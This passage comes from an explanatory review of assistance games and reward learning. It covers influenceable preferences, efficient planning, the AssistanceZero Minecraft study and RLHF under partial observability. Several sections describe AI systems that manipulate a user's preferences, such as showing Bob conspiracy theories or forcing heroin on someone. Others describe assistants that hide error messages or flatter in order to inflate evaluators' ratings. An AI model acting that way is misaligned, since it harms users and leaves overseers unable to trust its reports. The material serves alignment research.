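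Armstrong answered that a machine with better foresight could make the person's behaviour look perfectly rational by attributing a more complicated taste to them, such as liking heroin if someone has forced it on them. The original CIRL excludes such a reward because it depends on history, but the reward can be included if the state records that history. The machine's model then keeps θ fixed, but in practice the machine chooses which half of θ applies by forcing heroin on the person or not. A rational person's behaviour also doesn't determine the scale of each half. If every reward in the heroin half were ten times as large, the person would act the same way, but the machine could have a much stronger reason to force the drug on them.

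Christiano replied that he couldn't construct a Bayesian machine that would manipulate people like this unless its designers made the person's preferences depend on the machine's actions in its model, which he thought they would have no reason to do. But if people's preferences do depend on what machines do, a model that leaves this out is wrong about the person.

### Rewards that change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models people whose reward functions can change. In its first example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Some time afterwards, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. Alice may be equally well informed both times, unlike people in the bandit game, who gradually discover a fixed reward.

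In their dynamic-reward MDP, θ stands for the person's cognitive state, which includes anything that affects how they evaluate events, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change this as well as the outside world, with probability

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

and each θ has its own reward function R_θ(s, a, s′). The same event can therefore have several values. If one policy is best according to every θ that the person could reach, the machine should follow it. Otherwise Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous. Adding θ to the state, as one adds memory for a non-Markovian reward, doesn't remove the ambiguity, because someone still has to decide which θ should judge each step.

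In another example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially values being shown them at −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values each further showing at 100, but he returns to normal if the system stops. Showing them every day for five days gets −100 + 4 × 100 = 300 if we score each day by Bob's values that day, 500 if we score every day by his final values, and −500 if we use his original values. Doing nothing gets 0 in all three cases.

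Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives:

| Objective | Who judges each step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at that moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores everyone the person was before the influence |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in early preferences and make the later person miserable |
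| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the machine | Gives up on helping them improve on that, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at that moment, with any influence on their rewards forbidden | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, ignoring all later steps | Limits what the machine can do, and can still reward influence |
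| Privileged reward | One reward function that the designers select | Requires a contested choice, and can still reward influence |
| ParetoUD | Every reachable version of the person | May permit only inaction |

A machine that judges everything by the original θ can still have an incentive to change it. Carroll and colleagues give an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. By his initial reward, an assistant should push him to become one and keep him at it. But becoming a poet changes his preferences, and he then hates being one and values each further step at −10.

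Shortening the machine's planning horizon isn't a reliable fix either. With Bob, the real-time objective favours influence only from the third day, so a shorter horizon prevents it. But clickbait attracts people now and makes them distrust the recommendations later. A machine that plans only one step ahead always chooses clickbait, whereas a longer horizon lets it take the later distrust into account. Carroll and colleagues also proved that, in a simple class of problems where one reward function can change into another but not back, the real-time objective always favours influence over a long enough horizon if the person's average reward is higher after the change.

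ParetoUD, their own proposal, allows a policy only if every reachable version of the person considers it at least as good as the machine doing nothing. Among those policies, it picks a Pareto optimal one, treating the versions as separate principals. The rule could allow education that both the earlier and the later person welcome. In Bob's case, it allows only inaction, because ordinary Bob objects to ever seeing the conspiracy theories. The rule also needs a definition of doing nothing, which is hard to give for a system people already use every day.

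We can't determine mathematically which objective is right. If the same numbers described exercise that Bob hates on the first day and values afterwards, many people would want the machine to influence him. The real-time result also depends on comparing numbers across two versions of Bob, which raises the same problem of units as comparing two people. If Bob the conspiracy theorist valued each showing at 10 instead of 100, influencing him would give a higher total only from the twelfth day.

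Carroll and colleagues assume that the designers already know every θ and how each action changes it, so better inference wouldn't remove the difficulty. Their examples prove that each objective can fail, but don't show how often it would. They note that recommender systems that maximise clicks resemble the real-time objective, while RLHF for chatbots resembles the final one, since people judge an answer after reading it. Judging answers this way may reward flattery.

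### Norms for a role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue more radically that preferences are the wrong target, because people derive them from values and reasons. They describe a decision in three stages: a person evaluates the options by separate standards such as honesty or beauty, weighs these standards against one another where they can, and then acts. Someone choosing between poverty in a democracy and material security without political freedom may be unable to weigh the standards against each other, but a single reward function would still rank the two options.

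They accept reward learning in some settings. When people buy groceries or plan a trip, they are usually willing to trade quality against cost, and a learned reward can represent those trade-offs. The problem arises with an assistant that serves someone for years and in every part of life. Giving it a separate reward for each context isn't enough, because if it adds up rewards across contexts, it has an incentive to persuade its user to give it easier instructions.

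They propose norms suited to such an assistant's role. A good assistant is uncertain about what someone wants, and doesn't assume without good reason that a preference from one part of their life applies to another. It helps people make hard choices without pretending to know the best option. It lets their values grow and change without manipulating them, and it may refuse to help them harm others. An assistant that followed these norms would not turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, even if he would be more satisfied as one.

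Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that developers already align models with something like a standard, rather than with anyone's personal preferences. In RLHF, people usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they would enjoy it. Their judgements are evidence about that standard, so a reward model can be useful without representing anyone's true reward.

The norms don't yet decide Alice's case, because respect for her values might favour her first request while respect for her autonomy might favour her second. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that society will have to settle the standards collectively, and that an assistant still has to learn each user's preferences to meet those standards. Their proposal rules out some clear abuses, but a designer still has to decide what counts as acceptable influence.

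### What the defenders reply

Defenders of assistance games don't generally claim that θ is stored somewhere in the brain. Hadfield-Menell said on Filan's podcast, AXRP (2021), that these games are mainly valuable as a way of thinking about AI that doesn't presuppose an obvious and measurable goal. In a discussion of *IRL in general environments*, a researcher defending the Berkeley centre denied that anyone there planned to run IRL to find "the one true utility function", but conceded that Russell still gave that impression. But if θ is only a modelling device, a proof that a machine does well according to θ is reassuring only to the extent that θ is a good stand-in for what matters.

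Another defence is to widen the machine's uncertainty. According to a commenter on Armstrong's post, Hadfield-Menell was already considering machines with joint hypotheses about a person's reward and their psychology. This would deal with the house-building robot if one of its hypotheses described how people really respond to hidden flaws. The hypotheses could also include several ways of combining Armstrong's partial models. But probabilities suit questions that have an answer. If nothing about Derek determines whether his ambition or his later misery should count for more, no observation can settle it. The machine's "probabilities" then act as weights on two competing versions of him, and whoever wrote the prior chose those weights.

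After discussing the matter with Russell, Christiano reported a view that avoids some of this, though he warned that he might have misunderstood it. On this view, people have preferences about how to think through moral questions. A machine could learn those preferences and then deliberate in a way that people endorse, without having to infer a finished set of values from their behaviour. The fixed reward would then concern how to deliberate, which people may agree on more, but Alice could change her mind about that too.

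Defenders also ask what would replace θ. Christiano told Armstrong that anyone who gives up on fixed, hidden preferences should explain why, and that the alternatives still need a model linking what people say and do to what the machine should infer. A reader of *Biased reward-learning in CIRL* asked how an AI could be expected to work out what someone wants if that person can't. Carroll and colleagues offer no objective that works everywhere. They point out that people manage, without a theory, to help friends whose wishes change, and they hope machines can learn similarly acceptable compromises.

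Some work from 2026 still assumes a fixed reward, including Saracay and colleagues' tests with simulated shoppers. If the examples a shopper saw could change the item they were looking for, the researchers would first have to decide which item counted as the right one.

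## Does the approach work at realistic scale?

Even when a person has one fixed reward and knows what it is, the robot's best policy in an assistance game may be too hard to compute. The robot has to plan for every belief it might form about the reward. Those beliefs depend on what the person does, and a person who is teaching chooses their actions according to how the robot will respond. According to *AssistanceZero*, earlier work had solved only small games, mostly on grids with about ten or fewer possible rewards.

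### Planning with fewer choices

In the original solution method, an imaginary coordinator chooses the robot's action and a rule that gives the person an action for every possible θ. Malik and colleagues tested a faster method in a simulated kitchen where only the person knows θ, which is the recipe to make. At each step, each player adds one ingredient or does nothing, so with two ingredients each player has three actions. With six possible recipes, there are 3⁶ = 729 rules for the person, so the coordinator in the original method has 729 × 3 = 2,187 choices at every step.

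Most of these rules are not worth considering. A plan for the robot consists of its next action and its response to whatever the person does. Given such a plan, someone who knows θ can work out which of their own actions is best, and so can the planning program. It therefore only has to compare plans for the robot, with three possible first actions instead of 2,187 choices. The value of a plan that starts with action aᴿ is

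V(s, θ) = R(s, θ) + γ max over aᴴ of Σ p(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) V′(s′, θ)

where V′ is the value of whatever the plan prescribes after the person takes action aᴴ. Malik and colleagues proved that this shortcut still finds an optimal policy. It can also allow for human error, by replacing the maximum with an average weighted by the Boltzmann formula.

| Possible recipes | Original method | Modified method |
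|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | Ran out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | Ran out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

Adding ingredients made the problem harder than adding recipes did. With three ingredients, the modified method took five seconds, while the original hadn't finished after two hours. An approximate version of the modified method could handle seven ingredients.

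The solutions worked best when the person taught the robot. With four recipes and three ingredients, the person and robot made the right dish more than 90 per cent of the time when the simulated person was teaching, even with Boltzmann-style errors. When the person cooked as though alone, they succeeded about 70 per cent of the time without errors and 40 per cent with them. Malik and colleagues found some signs of teaching in a pilot study with real people, but they call that study very preliminary.

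### What an efficient algorithm can guarantee

Two papers from July 2026 take opposite approaches to the amount of computation that planning requires. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* examines what an efficient algorithm can guarantee in every game of one kind, which is played over many rounds. In each round, the person sees θ and acts, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both see the reward. Seeing the reward makes the assistant's task easier than in the original game, where it never does.

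With ten possible values of θ and three actions for each player, there are 3¹⁰ policies for the person and 3³ for the assistant, or about 1.6 million pairs. To search them efficiently, we can think of the assistant's policy as a menu. Each item pairs one of the person's actions with the assistant's response, and the person picks the best item for their current θ. Adding an item to a long menu helps no more than adding it to a shorter version of the same menu. For problems with this kind of diminishing returns, efficient algorithms can guarantee 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible total.

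The paper proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP = NP. RP = NP would mean fast randomised algorithms exist for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, which most computer scientists doubt. The limit applies to the hardest games, so an assistant may do much better in an ordinary one.

The two players can learn separately if the person rarely changes policy and the assistant adapts quickly. Their total shortfall from the 63 per cent benchmark then grows roughly as T^(3/4) over T rounds, so halving the average shortfall takes about 16 times as many rounds. If they share a code from the start, the total grows roughly as √T, and halving the average takes about four times as many rounds. The value of θ may change from round to round, but not in response to what the players have done, so the guarantee doesn't cover people whose preferences the assistant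 influences.

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac instead look for games that are easy to solve because the person can reveal their goal in one move without losing any reward. The algorithm first works out what the person would do alone and how a robot that expected this would respond. Then, for each goal, it finds the person's best move given that robot's responses. If each goal has a different best move and none of these moves loses reward, the robot can treat each move as a signal of the person's goal. The number of calculations is proportional to the number of goals times each player's number of actions.

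One step in this reasoning requires the imagined robot to make mistakes. In the block example from the same paper, a robot that strongly expects the tall shape will build it whatever the person does, so someone who wants the wide shape has no reason to prefer either move. If the imagined robot occasionally errs, putting a block at the side makes the wide shape slightly more likely. A perfectly rational person would act on even a tiny advantage, but a real person might not. Suppose the robot starts with a 20 per cent probability that the person wants the wide shape, and the imagined robot has a β of 1. If the person's β is 10, a block at the side raises that probability to 95 per cent. If the person's β is 1, the probability rises only to 31 per cent, and the robot still builds the wrong shape.

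The method also needs a separate action for each goal, so it can't handle more goals than the person has actions. It doesn't even cover the paperclip game, because some people in that game have to give up a little reward to teach the robot.

### A building game with 10⁴⁰⁰ goals

Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues built a much larger test for *AssistanceZero* (2025), based on the video game Minecraft. A person and an assistant build a house together on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each empty or holding one of nine kinds of block. Only the person sees the blueprint. Each correct placement or removal of a block is worth 1, and each incorrect one is worth −1. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals and over 20,000 actions, although only a few of the actions are possible at any moment.

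Laidlaw and colleagues fixed a simulated person and looked for the assistant's best response, which means solving an ordinary POMDP, rather than finding the best policies for both players. They first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves a policy by trial and error, but the resulting assistant did almost nothing. Early in training, most blocks it placed were wrong, and the reward also depended on what the person did, so the assistant had trouble learning which of its own actions had helped.

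Rewarding the assistant only for the blocks it placed, and adding a training signal for correct placement, helped slightly. But Laidlaw and colleagues point out that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, since the assistant might stop the person from placing blocks so it could place them itself.

Their own algorithm, also called AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go by searching through possible continuations. AlphaZero has to know what each move leads to and how good the result is. In an assistance game, both depend on the unknown θ, so AssistanceZero trains a neural network to make four predictions from everything that has happened so far:

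- which action the assistant should take
- how much reward is still to come
- which block belongs in each cell
- what the person will do next

The search repeatedly imagines ways the game could continue. At each step it picks the assistant's action a with the highest value of

Q(h, a) + c × π(a | h) × √N(h) / (1 + N(h, a))

Here h is the history so far, Q is the average result of trying a in earlier simulations, and π is the network's initial probability for a. N(h) is the number of simulations that have passed through h, and N(h, a) is the number of those that tried a. The second term favours actions that look promising but the search has rarely tried, and c sets its weight. The search then draws the person's action from the network's prediction and averages the reward over the possible blueprints. If the network gives a 70 per cent probability to a plank in some cell, placing one there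 is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. At 40 per cent it is worth −0.2, so the assistant should wait unless placing the plank has other benefits.

After each batch of games, the network learns to imitate the actions the search preferred and to predict the actual rewards, blueprints and human actions. The true blueprints are available for training because the trainers chose them. The table shows how the assistants did with a simulated person and houses that were not in the training set.

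| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

AssistanceZero did just as well when it chose actions straight from the network, without searching, so its advantage came from better training rather than from extra computation during the game.

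### Which simulated person to train with

An assistant trained with an unrealistic simulated person may not help a real one. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated people. Two had learned to maximise reward, one with PPO and a bonus for random behaviour that makes it roughly Boltzmann-rational. Three imitated recordings of five real people, who had played 18 games between them. Three combined imitation with a search for high-reward actions. The table gives the best version of each of the last two kinds. Prediction error is the cross-entropy on games that real people played alone, and lower is better.

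| Simulated person | Prediction error | House completed in 5 minutes | In 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only, PPO | 12.23 | 96% | 99% |
| Reward only, AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation only | 1.89 | 17% | 41% |
| Imitation and search | 1.98 | 44% | 75% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 80% |

The reward-only models predicted people badly and built far too fast. Imitation alone predicted individual actions best, but its small errors accumulated and made it too slow. The combined model came close to real people on both measures, and models of this kind produced the best assistants. Imitation worked better when the model could remember earlier moves, since a model with memory can adjust to how skilled a particular player seems to be. The paper's formal definition, however, assumes that the person's policy depends only on the current state and θ.

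### Results with real people

Laidlaw and colleagues also trained two assistants with methods that developers use for language models. The first learned from 10,000 simulated games without blueprints to predict what people do next, much as a code-completion tool does. They made the second by training the first further to imitate a human expert who had helped in the recorded games, a step called supervised fine-tuning. A simulated person took 245 building actions alone, 240 with the first assistant, 241 with the second and 179 with the AssistanceZero assistant, which built 26 per cent of the house itself.

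In the human study, 16 people each built a house once for practice, then built it alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in random order. They rated the helpfulness of the fine-tuned assistant 1.7 on a five-point scale, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several people were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. If they removed one or two misplaced blocks, it removed similar ones.

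This is good evidence that a huge number of possible goals does not by itself make assistance games unusable. But Laidlaw and colleagues gave each person a complete blueprint, so the experiment couldn't test what happens when people are unsure what they want or change their minds. The assistant had also trained on other houses from the same collection as the test houses. The researchers didn't compare it with RLHF, because they thought people would find it too hard to judge single actions such as a step to the left.

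### RLHF as inference from choices

Developers of chatbots widely use RLHF, which also infers a reward from what people choose. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that one formula can describe many kinds of feedback. The modeller specifies which options the person had and what behaviour ψ(c) each option c stands for. The person then picks c with probability

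P(c | r) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′))), summed over all the options c′

| What the person does | What else they could have done | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers one clip to another | Prefer the other clip | The clip itself |
| Demonstrates a task | Give any other demonstration | The demonstration itself |
| Switches a robot off | Leave it on | Stopping there, or carrying on as planned |
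| Gives an instruction | Give any other instruction | Everything that fits the instruction |

The meaning of an instruction depends partly on what else the person could have said. A robot that stands still obeys "don't go into the water", but someone who wanted it to stand still would probably have said so.

In RLHF, people choose between two pieces of behaviour, such as two answers to the same question. Developers then fit the reward model that makes the recorded preferences most probable. RLHF, like IRL, therefore depends on a model of human behaviour.

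Training a machine on people's ratings of its answers leaves out much of what distinguishes an assistance game. The person judges the machine's behaviour from outside instead of acting alongside it. The machine is trained to produce highly rated answers, usually one at a time, so it has little reason to ask what the user wants or to allow for several possibilities. It can also get higher ratings by misleading the person who rates it.

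Laidlaw and colleagues outline how developers could train a language model with an assistance game instead. Messages would be the actions, and a written task description would be θ. One language model would play the user, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would then benefit from asking questions, and fooling the user wouldn't help if the judge noticed. The paper doesn't test this, and it would work only as well as the simulated user and the judge.

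### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied RLHF when evaluators can't see everything the machine does. In their model, the evaluator forms a belief about what happened and judges according to the Boltzmann formula, using the average return under that belief. Standard RLHF treats the judgement as a response to what really happened.

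In one of their examples, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose it has installed a driver, worth 1, and can try to install a second program. The attempt succeeds half the time, which adds 1, and fails half the time, which subtracts 5. When the log mentions only the driver, the evaluator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a hidden failure, so they value what they see at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (1 − 5) = 0.5.

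| Assistant's policy | True average return | Average return as it looks to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Install only the driver | 1 | 0.5 |
| Try the second program and show errors | −1 | −1 |
| Try the second program and hide errors | −1 | 1.25 |

RLHF would select the third policy, although the first is best. The third makes the assistant's work look better than it is, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation. They also describe overjustification, in which the assistant gives up real value to make a good impression, for instance by filling the log with needless detail. They proved that when each state always produces the same observation, any suboptimal policy that RLHF selects shows at least one of these faults.

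If the learner knows the evaluator's beliefs, it can sometimes correct for the errors they cause. In the example, comparisons show that the evaluator rates a log showing only the driver 4.5 higher than a visible failure. The learner knows that the evaluator, seeing this log, believes there is a 90 per cent chance that nothing failed, so it can recover the true difference of 4.5 / 0.9 = 5. In other cases, even a learner with perfect knowledge of the beliefs faces so much ambiguity that its regret can be arbitrarily high.

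Real evaluators make such mistakes. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was meant to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes thought the hand had grasped the ball when it was only in front of it, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour. If the learner were given the evaluators' beliefs, it could attribute the reward to grasping.

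Evaluators can't realistically have a probability for every possible sequence of events, so Lang and Forré describe a belief as a list of features, such as "the hand grasped the ball", with a number for how strongly each seems to be present. The evaluator's score is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by how much the evaluator values the feature. The learner can recover the values that matter if the beliefs vary enough. If an evaluator always believes that a robot was equally fast and tidy, for example, the learner can't infer from the scores which of the two the evaluator cares about.

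The learner doesn't need the exact list of features, as long as its model can represent every pattern of values and judgements that the true model allows. Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model. Their paper is theoretical, so it is still unknown whether this would work with real evaluators.

### Two verdicts on the field

Lawrence Chan, who led the work on people who are still learning what they want, wrote in 2026 that methods like assistance games had proved too hard to apply to large models and complicated settings, and that the theory hadn't been very fruitful either. By 2022, the usual approach was RLHF, which doesn't have a person acting alongside the machine or explicitly model their uncertainty. In *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, Chan adds that his own paper's main lesson was new to its intended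 readers but not that useful, because human learning is so hard to model.

Chan also thinks that some problems researchers found by studying IRL turned out to be real problems for language models. He describes the study of such formalisms as largely abandoned, but some work continues. Shallow Review's *Assistance games, assistive agents* lists this work as a research area and cites recent papers, including one on training language models to empower people.

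Joar Skalse argues for more theory in *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*. A chess program that imitates strong players might become slightly better than any of them by combining their best moves. To invent new strategies and far surpass them, it needs something like a reward to maximise. Skalse expects the same to be true in other domains, so developers will need to know when they can trust a learned reward and what happens when it is slightly wrong. IRL is attractive because ordinary behaviour provides far more data than deliberate feedback. But Skalse thinks researchers should probably give up on IRL if small errors in the behavioural model cause large errors in the learned reward.

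These verdicts are compatible because Chan is judging what the methods have achieved, while Skalse is arguing that the questions behind them will matter. Skalse's argument doesn't show that the reward has to come from observing people, since in chess, for example, the rules supply it. Inference from people is most useful for tasks where nobody can write down a test of success.

Developers can also describe the behaviour they want in words. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026) explains how its Claude models should act and why, and sets firm rules for some high-stakes cases. The company uses the document in training. This avoids inferring a standard from behaviour, but someone must still judge whether a model meets the standard, and may see only part of what the model did.
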